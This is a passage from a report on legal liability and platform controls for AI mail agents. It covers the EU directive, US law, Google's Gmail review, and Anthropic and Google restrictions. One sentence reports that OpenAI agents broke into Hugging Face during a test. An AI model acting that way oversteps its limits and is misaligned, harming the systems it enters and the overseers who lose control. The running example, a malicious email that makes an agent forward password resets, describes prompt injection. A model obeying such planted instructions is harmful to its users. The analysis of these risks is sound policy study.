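People can't sue a company directly under a directive, so each country has to write the rules into its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists three countries that had done so by August 2026: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October, and the government promulgated it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

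A family in a country that misses the deadline would have to sue under the old national law. The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a consumer can't enforce a directive against a private company if the country hasn't put it into national law. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. *Francovich* (1991) might also give the family a claim against the state for its delay.

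### Injury, property and data

The directive covers only damage suffered by individuals, and only certain kinds of damage:

| Kind of damage | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the person also uses the data for work |
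| Purely financial loss | Not by itself |
| Leaked data and other privacy violations | Not by itself |
| Discrimination | Not by itself |

Januschewsky notes that the new law drops the €500 deductible for property damage. This matters for software because one flaw can cause small losses to many people.

Under the directive, work use limits compensation for data more than for other property. A laptop used for both work and private life is covered, but a file used for both is not. A freelance photographer who puts a few family pictures in a portfolio could therefore lose the right to compensation for those pictures.

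For a mail agent, the exclusion of leaked data is more serious. An attacker who copies ten years of private correspondence destroys nothing, so the directive gives the victim no claim. Data protection law may give one, but mainly against whoever was responsible for processing the mail. That is probably not the developer of a self-hosted agent, who usually doesn't receive the mail.

### A family's photographs and savings

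Suppose an attacker sends an email that makes the hypothetical mail agent forward a family's password-reset messages back. The attacker uses one to enter the family's online photo album and delete the only copies of their pictures, and another to enter their bank account and transfer €8,000 abroad. The family lives in a country that has transposed the directive, and the agent first reached the market after 8 December.

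At stage A, the developer gives the agent away and earns nothing from it. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it gives the family no claim against the developer for either loss. They could still sue under national negligence rules, but some of these are more lenient towards people who give things away. Under section 521 of Germany's Civil Code, for instance, a donor is generally liable only for intent or gross negligence.

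The family might also consider a claim against the company that supplied the model. It sells access to software, which is a product under the directive, and it can probably pay damages. A court would have to decide whether the model was defective because it followed the attacker's instruction. The company would argue that the fault lay in the agent's design, which gave so much power to a model exposed to strangers' mail. But the directive requires courts to consider how a product will foreseeably work with other products, so the claim has some chance, though no court has tested it.

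At stage B, the family can sue the developer's company if they bought the paid edition. They can probably also sue if they used the free edition, because the directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. The free edition probably counts as commercial here, as it does under the AI Act.

The company would owe the family compensation for the material loss caused by the deletion. If a specialist charges €900 to recover the pictures, the family can claim €900. If the album service restores them from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate. If the pictures are gone for good, there is little material loss to compensate, because family photographs have almost no market value. Compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. According to Freeman and colleagues, Germany's draft refers to general civil law, which mostly reserves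 such compensation for harm to a person's body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination.

The €8,000 is probably a purely financial loss, which the directive excludes. A bank balance is a claim against the bank, and the theft neither damaged a physical thing nor destroyed the family's data. The family could argue that "property" includes money in an account, since the directive doesn't define the word, but its recitals make this argument difficult. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is not strictly liable for lost money.

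The line between data and money can produce odd results. If the attacker had deleted the only key to the family's cryptocurrency, the family could claim the value of the coins they could no longer reach, because the directive covers all material losses that result from the destruction of data. The same loss would probably be excluded if the attacker copied the key and moved the coins.

At stage C, another company has built the hobbyist's free code into its own product and supplied that product to the family. That company is liable for damage the code causes, while the hobbyist is not, because the hobbyist never placed the code on the market. The family can therefore sue the company over a flaw for which no manufacturer was liable at stage A.

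| Stage | Who owes compensation for the photographs | Who owes compensation for the €8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A: free hobby project | Nobody, unless the family can show that the model was defective | Probably nobody |
| B: paid edition | The developer's company | Probably nobody |
| B: free edition | Probably the developer's company | Probably nobody |
| C: another company's product | The other company | Probably nobody |

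The table covers only the Product Liability Directive, but the family's best chance of recovering the money is through their bank. Under the EU's payment services directive of 2015, a bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer loses at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The attacker made the transfer, so it was unauthorised. The bank might still argue that letting an AI agent handle password resets was grossly negligent.

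The family's position would be weaker if they had given the agent access to the account and it had made the transfer itself, because the bank could then argue that they had authorised the agent's payments. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by the bank's own AI agent.

### Recourse against a small supplier

If the code at stage C came from a company instead of a hobbyist, the family could claim the full amount from either company. The company that paid could then try to recover some or all of the money from the other, which lawyers call recourse. A large company could therefore recover what it paid from the three-person firm that wrote the faulty component.

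The directive lets the larger company waive recourse against the software supplier by contract if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. Under the EU's definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The waiver doesn't stop the family from suing the supplier.

Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows firms to agree to waive recourse. Either way, a small firm needs the larger company's agreement and may have little bargaining power. If it uses the MIT licence, it could point to the licence's disclaimer of liability for any claim. Whether that general disclaimer counts as a waiver of recourse is unsettled, so a separate clause would be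 safer.

### Stores and sellers abroad

An online platform can be liable if it manufactured, imported or distributed the defective product itself. A platform that only brings buyers and sellers together can be liable only if it lets consumers conclude contracts with traders and presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform, or someone under its control, supplied it. The injured person must also have asked it to identify a responsible company in the EU or the platform's own supplier, and the platform must have failed to do so within a month.

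ClawHub would rarely meet these conditions. Most of its publishers seem to be hobbyists rather than traders, and their names appear on their skills. The 23 skills with names like "@OpenClaw/" might have misled an average consumer about who supplied them, but the rule also requires a trader and a consumer contract. Skills that consist only of written instructions may not be products, because the directive excludes information. A claimant could argue, however, that the agent executes them much like a program.

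The EU's Digital Services Act separately exempts a host, such as a store, from liability for users' illegal content, generally as long as the host doesn't know about the content or acts quickly once it does. OpenClaw left deleted malicious skills in a public backup despite warnings. A host that does this could lose the exemption, but a victim would still need another law that made the host liable.

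The directive also tries to give victims someone in Europe to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too. This works for goods that arrive through an importer, such as a toaster, but someone who downloads an agent directly from a developer outside the EU may have no importer or representative to sue.

### "As is" in American courts

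In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law, much of it made by judges. American law also has strict product liability, but according to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, it applies to people "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". A hobbyist at stage A could argue that they are not in that business.

Courts also have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The ruling may help someone who sues over an agent's missing safeguards, but it doesn't bind other courts.

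No reported American decision appears to have settled what the developer of a free agent tool owes its users. A user would probably have to claim negligence, which means showing that the developer had a duty to take care, breached it, and caused a loss that the law compensates. Giving something away doesn't rule out such a duty. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, even a donor may have to warn about dangers they know of and the recipient is unlikely to notice. The developer may still be responsible when an attacker's crime causes the loss, if the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless.

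The nearest case on open-source developers is the English case *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), in which a company sued developers of Bitcoin software to make them help it recover coins that it said hackers had put out of its reach. The Court of Appeal found it arguable that the developers owed coin owners a duty to help and allowed the case to go to trial. Tulip dropped the case in 2024, before a court decided whether that duty existed.

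The developer's main defence would be the licence. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, words like "as is" normally exclude a seller's implied promises about quality. Some states, including Massachusetts, restrict this for consumer goods. A free download isn't usually a sale, so a stage A developer probably made no such promises. The MIT licence also disclaims liability for negligence, by excluding claims in "tort or otherwise".

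That part of the licence is less dependable. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold users to terms that appeared below the download button for a free program, because they could download the program without seeing the terms. Many users of an agent tool never open its licence file. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), California's Supreme Court held that a release generally can't excuse gross negligence, an extreme failure to take care. A spouse whose pictures were in the shared album may never have accepted a licence.

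### When only money is missing

Even a careless developer may owe nothing for the €8,000. American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to their property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a gas leak led thousands of residents to leave the area. California's Supreme Court denied the businesses compensation, partly because allowing their claims would have left no clear limit on who could sue. A flaw in popular software raises the same concern.

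Some courts make exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital company and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim for the financial losses because the employer had a duty to protect the data it had collected and stored. This reasoning could apply to a firm that hosts an agent and keeps its customers' tokens. It is a poor fit for the developer of a self-hosted agent, who never held the data.

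Compensation for the photographs would also be uncertain. American judges have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage, mostly in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona found physical damage in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), while a federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data is not tangible property. The EU's directive is much clearer about lost data.

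American consumers can also claim stolen money from their bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits their loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they report it promptly. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by someone the customer gave access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether an AI agent counts as such a person appears to be untested.

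### Section 230 and a store's own promises

American law protects software stores more strongly than EU law does. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In a closely related case, *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet program from Apple's App Store. A federal appeals court held that section 230 blocked claims that Apple should have screened out the program, but not consumer protection claims based on Apple's own statements that the store was safe.

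ClawHub would probably have the same protection if a ClawHavoc victim complained that nobody had reviewed the skill. The reviews it has run since June complicate this, because labels such as "clean" are the store's own statements. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine that had given them its seal of approval. The case would be less help to someone whose money was stolen, because she had suffered a physical injury, and OpenClaw has warned users that its scans have limits. Still, a store that publishes the results of imperfect checks may face more legal risk than one that does no checks and makes no promises.

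### California's AB 316 and two federal bills

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exception for hobbyists. It doesn't create a new right to compensation, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the victim was careless. For example, the developer of a mail agent couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model decided to forward a message, but could still argue that the attacker was responsible.

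Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, which Senator Lummis introduced in June, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information. It would not affect a family using a mail agent at home. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

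### Developers who cannot pay

Liability can also prevent harm, because people who expect to pay for damage have a reason to avoid causing it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this incentive fails when they can't pay in full. Someone with €5,000 can lose only €5,000, whatever the court awards, so they have no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount.

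Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance each year of causing €100,000 of damage, and €2,000 worth of work would halve that risk. The work would prevent €5,000 of expected damage (5 percent of €100,000), so it is worth doing. But under strict liability, a developer with €5,000 in assets would reduce their expected payments by only €250. They would need at least €40,000 in assets before the work paid for itself.

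Liability for negligence gives developers a somewhat stronger incentive to do the work. If courts regard the work as part of reasonable care, a developer who does it owes nothing, and so avoids the whole 10 percent risk of liability instead of half of it. The work then pays for itself once €20,000 is at stake. This advantage depends on courts identifying the right precaution, which is difficult while experts still disagree about how to secure agents.

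Many developers of small tools would fall below either figure, and forming a company doesn't necessarily change this. If the stage B company has €10,000 in its account, its creditors normally can't reach its founder's savings. Recovering money from an anonymous developer is even harder. ClawHub once required publishers to have only a week-old GitHub account, so a victim may not know whom to sue. Even if the developer's name is known, suing someone on another continent could easily cost more than the family's €900.

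### Insurance and integrators

Insurance could correct the incentive. An insurer that has to cover the full €100,000 would expect to pay €10,000 a year without the extra work and €5,000 with it. If the premium reflects that difference, the developer saves €5,000 by doing €2,000 of work. But the insurer has to be able to check that the developer did the work, and Shavell warned that insurance can weaken incentives when insurers can't check.

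But people who can't pay damages have little reason to insure against them, so the law might have to make insurance compulsory. A hobbyist who gives software away is unlikely to pay €5,000 a year for cover. Cover may also be hard to get. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the wider range of claims the directive allows, including claims for lost data.

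The other reply to Shavell is to make someone with money responsible, as the directive does at stage C. A company that builds free code into its product can pay for the damage, and it can test the code first or choose something safer. The US *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 supported the same approach, arguing for moving liability to software vendors but not to the open-source developers whose components they use. This should work well for OpenClaw, but it doesn't help users of a connector that no company builds on.

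### The fear of losing volunteers

A developer who gives software away gains almost nothing from each additional user, but under strict liability each one would add to the developer's risk of having to pay damages. If the mail agent's 3,000 users each had a one in a thousand chance per year of losing €500, the developer could expect claims averaging €1,500 a year. The easiest way to avoid them would be to delete the project or publish it under a false name. Neither would make existing users safer, and a false name would make it harder for researchers to report flaws.

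The EU's exemption reflects this concern. heise's *Update for liability law* describes the German version as a way to keep incalculable liability risks from stifling innovation in the open-source community. Because of the exemption, nobody knows how many volunteers would stop publishing if they were liable. Negligence law already applies to them in principle, and they still publish, though perhaps only because hardly anyone sues them.

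American law offers narrower protection. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers of non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence. It might cover someone who contributes to OpenClaw through its foundation, but it doesn't cover an unpaid developer who publishes a mail agent on their own.

A middle course would make hobbyists liable only for gross negligence, such as knowingly leaving a stolen publishing token active. This would place little burden on careful volunteers, but it would also produce little compensation because of the problem Shavell described.

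### The European Parliament's dispute

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI systems, for example by requiring disclosure of evidence. Such claims follow national law, so in some countries they could have included purely financial losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

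On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, saying everyone expects the manufacturer to pay in that case. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

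Van Sparrentak's comparison leaves out much of what the Product Liability Directive covers. From 9 December, the seller of a defective agent is liable in much the same way as the maker of a defective charger, at least for injuries and for damage to property and private data. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation and sets no cybersecurity duty for an ordinary mail agent.

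Van Sparrentak and Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, disagree about harm that the directive doesn't cover. Van Sparrentak wants a law that covers the testing and development of AI, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in the summer. Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it has not yet placed on the market or put into service, and a company can't claim for damage it suffers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members saw such incidents as evidence of gaps in the law. Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is sufficient.

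Waiting for courts to interpret the new directive won't help the family recover their €8,000 from the seller, because the directive excludes purely financial loss and judges can't easily interpret that exclusion away. A new law could cover such losses when a company sells an agent with access to bank accounts or password resets. There is still a case for waiting, since no court has yet applied the directive, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects its practical effects to become clear only with the first judgments. The debate has mostly concerned large AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would not cover a small firm that rents a model and sells a mail agent.

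## Google, model companies and code hosts: private rules that can cut a tool off

Hardly any of the law described so far imposes duties on a hobbyist who gives away a mail agent, but the agent still depends on companies that can cut it off. Google controls access to Gmail, a model company usually supplies the model, and a code host or package registry distributes the program. These companies can act within hours under their own terms, without going to court first.

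### How Google reviews a Gmail app

An app that reads Gmail needs one of Google's restricted scopes and has to pass its strictest review. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that this takes six weeks, compared with ten working days for an app that only sends mail. Google's *Restricted scope verification* sets out the steps:

1. The developer shows who is behind the app. This requires a public home page on a domain the developer owns, with a privacy policy on the same domain.
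2. The developer declares every scope, chooses from a list of permitted application types, and explains why narrower permissions would not be enough.
3. The developer records a video of a user granting access and of what the app does with each permission.
4. If the app can access restricted data from or through a third-party server, an outside assessor approved by Google tests its security.
5. The developer repeats the review and the assessment at least every 12 months.

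The assessment follows the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) framework. Google places each app in a tier based on the sensitivity of its data, its number of users and some internal risk indicators. Assessors test the whole app every year, even if nothing has changed, and the developer has to fix all critical and high-severity findings to pass. Google may suspend an app's access if the developer leaves a critical vulnerability unfixed for too long.

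However, the assessment was not designed for agents. Its requirements come from a general standard for application security, according to Google's *Security Assessment*. *CASA Tier 2 Gmail OAuth*, an account of the process from the small mail tool Inbox Dog, lists problems such as unlimited attempts to create keys and no way for users to delete their data. These are worth fixing, but an app could fix them all and still follow instructions in a malicious email to forward password resets.

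The price of the security assessment has fallen a long way since Google announced the requirement in 2018. GMass' *My feelings on Google's $15,000-$75,000 OAuth verification process and security assessment* gives the original range in its title. Google charges nothing, and developers agree a fee with the assessor. Inbox Dog paid about $550 and expects to pay that every year. Temple (2026), in *CASA Assessment*, expected at least $675 per app. At the upper end, Leviathan Security's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* advertises $3,000 to $6,000, depending on how soon the work starts. Some developers could once scan their own apps for free, but *Casa verification* (D'Mello, 2024) quotes an email from Google ending that option.

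### Whether self-hosting avoids the review

Google does not require verification for personal-use apps, which are used only by the developer or by fewer than 100 people who all know the developer. Users have to click past a warning that the app is unverified. Apps still in testing and apps used only inside one organisation are also exempt.

These exceptions apply to a registration rather than to code. Before a program can ask for a Gmail token, someone has to register it in a Google Cloud project. If the developer of our mail agent registers it once and includes that registration in the download, Google treats it as a single app with 3,000 users. An unverified project can serve only 100 users over its lifetime, and Google disables sign-in once it reaches that cap.

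The developer of a self-hosted tool can instead avoid the review by telling each user to create their own project. Google then sees 3,000 apps with one user each, all of which appear to qualify as personal use, though the code is identical. Someone setting up rclone, a free program for copying files to online storage, received this advice in the forum thread *App Name verification failures on required publishing*.

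This route is inconvenient for someone who has never written code. The user has to create the project, switch on Gmail access, add their own address as a tester and ignore the warning. In *how to avoid app verification*, calvinguo found that Google revoked the token of an app in testing mode after a week. Changing the project's status to "in production" stops the weekly expiry, but the warning remains. Some accounts can't use the route at all. In *Blocked by Advanced Protection Despite OAuth Verification for My Gmail API App*, a user reports that Google's Advanced Protection Program, which is meant for people at high risk of attack, blocked a mail-deleting app they had written for themselves.

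Separate registrations also mean that Google can't cut off every user of a dangerous agent by suspending one project, as it could if 3,000 people shared a registration. And users get used to dismissing a warning that a malicious app would also trigger.

### The mail agent at stage A

| Registration | Users it can serve | Google's review | Single switch for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's, unverified | 100 in total | None | Yes |
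| The developer's, verified | More than 100 | About six weeks, then yearly | Yes |
| One for each user | One each | None | No |

It is unclear whether the developer would have to pay an assessor for the verified option. Google's page on restricted scopes ties the assessment to the use of servers, which might exempt our agent because the mail goes straight from Gmail to the user's machine. But Google's page on security assessments mentions no such condition, and a reply in *What happened to local app Gmail API access*, on Google's security forum, says that running locally does not automatically exempt an app with more than 100 users. The agent also sends each message to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers, so the developer would have trouble arguing that no server is involved.

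Google also bars developers from using Gmail data to train general models, and its FAQ says the data may be used only with "personalized" models, such as one that runs entirely on the user's device. Taken literally, this would forbid a tool from using an ordinary rented model to answer mail. Google probably doesn't intend that, because the FAQ also allows transfers of data needed for a feature the user has asked for. But if users choose their own model, the developer can't promise Google what the model's supplier will do with the mail.

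If an assessment is required, it would cost 18 cents per user per year at $550, or $1.50 at $4,500. That is little to pay for access to someone's entire mailbox, but the developer earns nothing and would pay the whole bill. Most hobbyists would probably write a page of instructions for registering a project instead. A firm that hosts the agent for paying strangers can't plausibly call that personal use, so it has to go through the review.

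### Anthropic and the flat-rate plan

Model companies sell subscriptions, which cost a fixed amount per month and have usage limits. They also sell access through API keys, which let programs use the model, and bill the key's owner for the amount of text processed. An agent that works all night can use far more computing than a person who chats for an hour, so many OpenClaw users connected their agents to a subscription.

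On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover use through OpenClaw. A customer email quoted in TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Code to Charge Extra for OpenClaw Usage* said the rule would soon extend to all outside agents. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that users could still run Claude in these tools if they paid for an API key or for "extra usage" on top of their plan. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said subscriptions had not been designed for the way such tools use the models. The Next Web (2026) put the rise in some users' costs at up to 50 times. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

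The rule then changed repeatedly. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that by 21 April OpenClaw's documentation said Anthropic staff had again allowed one form of subscription use. In mid-May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside agents, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) called a major reversal. OpenAI used the dispute to attract customers to its own coding tool, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic paused the credit plan on 15 June, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that use in third-party apps still counts towards a subscription's ordinary limits. Three weeks after the pause, however, a critic's blog post, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy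 Steps* (2026), quoted a warning in another agent, Pi, that Claude subscribers would pay extra for every use.

As of November, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps, sending their users' requests through a subscription, or collecting or storing users' Claude logins. Users may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. Anthropic may enforce these rules without notice.

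OpenClaw works within these limits by starting the copy of Claude Code on the user's machine and letting it handle the login. OpenClaw's guide to using Claude, *Anthropic*, describes a second method, in which the user pastes a long-lived subscription token into OpenClaw. OpenClaw then sends requests that carry a Claude Code version number. Anthropic could argue that this breaks its rule on storing logins. OpenClaw's maintainers could reply that they never receive the token, which stays with the user.

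### Google's suspensions in February 2026

Google acted more abruptly. Over a weekend in February, it suspended users, some paying $250 a month, who had connected OpenClaw to its coding platform, Antigravity. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, wrote that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*. He acknowledged that some affected users had not known they were breaking the terms. In Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026), Steinberger compares Google unfavourably with Anthropic, which had at least contacted him about problems.

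Some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, which for many people would include mail and photos. Google said it had only blocked their access to Antigravity. *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026) links to one person who reported a ban after only connecting Gmail to OpenClaw, but nobody has confirmed the report. On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had suspended for using outside tools with Antigravity.

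The prohibition remained. Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding tool, lists using OpenClaw as an example of a violation that may lead to suspension. Google recommends an API key for people who want to use an outside coding agent.

### Security or business

Mohan's complaint was about capacity and Anthropic's email was about billing, so neither company mainly presented these restrictions as security measures. Both companies allow the same agents with an API key, though an OpenClaw installation with no sandbox is just as exposed when its owner pays by the amount of text. To protect users from unsafe agents, either company could have required a login on the control panel or approval before sending mail, whatever the payment method.

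The ban on collecting Claude logins is different because a developer who stores thousands of customers' logins on a server creates a target for thieves, which gives Anthropic a good reason to insist on its own sign-in page. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which also covers agents, is meant to prevent harm too, and the company may suspend anyone it suspects of breaking it. But that policy concerns what people do with the model and doesn't involve checking a hobbyist's code for flaws.

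The financial motive may be legitimate, since a company that sells computing at a loss to attract people to its own product can reasonably object when they use the computing elsewhere. One participant in a Google forum thread estimated that Antigravity costs 60 to 90 percent less than the same models at Google's list prices. The competitive motive is harder to rule out, because Anthropic and Google both sell agents that compete with OpenClaw, and Google's suspensions came a week after Steinberger moved to OpenAI.

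The price rules may have made some users less safe. According to OpenClaw's November guide, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens (a token here is a piece of text, not a credential), while the smaller Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 for short prompts. Users who lose a flat rate have a strong reason to choose the cheaper model, but OpenClaw warns against using smaller models to read strangers' mail.

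### Models with downloadable weights

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Someone who runs such a model at home has no account for the supplier to suspend. OpenClaw's guide also lists subscriptions from Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI, Chinese suppliers that have published weights for many of their models. Those subscriptions have their own terms, but a customer refused by one company can often get the same model from another host.

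Downloadable weights therefore considerably weaken a model company's power over agents, but the best models are still available only from their makers, and a large open model needs hardware that few households own. Downloadable weights also don't reduce a user's dependence on Gmail. A user can change an agent's model in a minute, but moving to a new email address takes much longer because correspondents will keep writing to the old one for years.

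### Registries and extension stores

Code hosts and registries know little about the people who publish on them. GitHub requires most people who contribute code to log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and the Python registry PyPI requires it of everyone. This makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't reveal who owns them. The official MCP registry checks only that publishers control the names they publish under. Google's store for Chrome extensions charges a one-time $5 fee and reviews submissions, and ClawHub now reviews skills too.

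When npm removes a malicious package, it can replace it with a harmless placeholder, which protects new users, but people who have already installed the package keep it. Browser-extension stores can also disable installed copies, because the browser regularly contacts the store. In February 2021, Google removed The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension for saving memory, after a new owner added suspicious code. Chrome then disabled the extension on about two million users' computers, and some of them lost the tabs it had suspended.

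Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor automatically uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has confirmed to be malicious. Cline offers its tool both as an extension for this editor and as a program on npm. The intruder in February 2026 published on npm, which had no way to automatically uninstall malicious programs. Checking an agent's connectors daily against OSV, a vulnerability database, could serve the same purpose, but whoever controlled such a list could also disable a competitor's product.

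### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that operates a website through a browser doesn't need OAuth or anyone's approval, because it logs in as the user and clicks the same buttons. A lawsuit that Amazon filed in November 2025 against Perplexity, an AI search company, concerns whether the website's owner may forbid this. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon says that it told Perplexity to stop, that Comet passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity got around a technical block. Amazon is suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

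Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon wants people to keep seeing its advertisements. Amazon has the stronger precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account owners had given permission.

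In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the order later that month, which let Comet continue for the time being. Neither ruling finally decided whether Comet's access was lawful.

If the first ruling stands, a bank or shop could exclude an agent by sending its developer a letter, even when a customer wants to use the agent. That could protect customers from a badly secured agent, but the site owner wouldn't need to give security as the reason. A ruling for Perplexity would leave site owners with technical blocks, which disguised agents can evade. Comet's assistant relies on Perplexity's servers, whereas the developer of a self-hosted agent never connects to anyone's account. It is uncertain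 whether a site owner could sue that developer or only the user.

### Speed, appeals and fees

These companies can stop a dangerous tool much faster than any public authority. Google cut off Antigravity users in a weekend, while most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties don't begin until December 2027. Private rules also reach developers whom the law can't find or make pay, because even an anonymous hobbyist abroad must register with Google to offer one Gmail app to thousands of strangers.

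Mistaken suspensions happen just as fast, and correcting them can be slow. In *I got banned in AntiGravity*, Mauricio_Thales could not tell what had triggered a suspension and received a reply that quoted the terms. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a user reports sending several appeals without an answer. Developers who ask beforehand may not get an answer either. In a thread on Google's developer forum, two developers asked whether the terms allow programs that start Google's own software without touching the login, and nobody from Google had answered by November.

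The EU's Digital Services Act gives developers some protection. Hosts such as GitHub must give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account for breaking their terms, and larger platforms must also handle complaints. A company that only sells access to a model may not count as a host, but it could still treat emergencies differently from commercial decisions. An agent that is stealing mail has to be stopped before any hearing, but Anthropic's billing change was not urgent enough to justify giving customers less than a day's notice.

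Self-interest also affects what companies offer free users. In May 2026, Google announced that it would end free access through the open-source Gemini CLI and move free users to Antigravity. FOSS Force (2026) notes that business customers with a licence kept their access.

Fixed fees are hardest on the smallest developers. According to GMass, even IFTTT, a popular service for linking apps, reduced its Gmail functions rather than meet the original requirements. GMass argued that Google should pay for the assessments itself. Today's lower prices weaken that argument for companies, but it is still a reasonable one for free tools. If Google paid the $550 for an open-source agent with thousands of users, the developer would have less reason to make each user register separately, and Google could still shut the agent down if someone took it over.

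## China, South Korea and the Netherlands: rules and warnings aimed at users

Google can cut off a Gmail app because the app depends on Google's servers. No government can similarly cut off a free program that people run on their own machines, and in early 2026 OpenClaw's developer was an Austrian moving to an American company. Authorities in China and the Netherlands, and employers in South Korea, therefore addressed the software's users. Some gave orders to their own staff, while others could only give advice.

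### Notices to Chinese banks and agencies

On 11 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The story, which The Star also published as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), cited unnamed people who knew of the notices. They said some employees could not install OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing installations to their superiors, who would check and possibly remove them. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

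Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, goes further than Bloomberg's sources did, since some of the notices allowed approved use. The article also mentions a separate warning from China's central bank about AI in finance.

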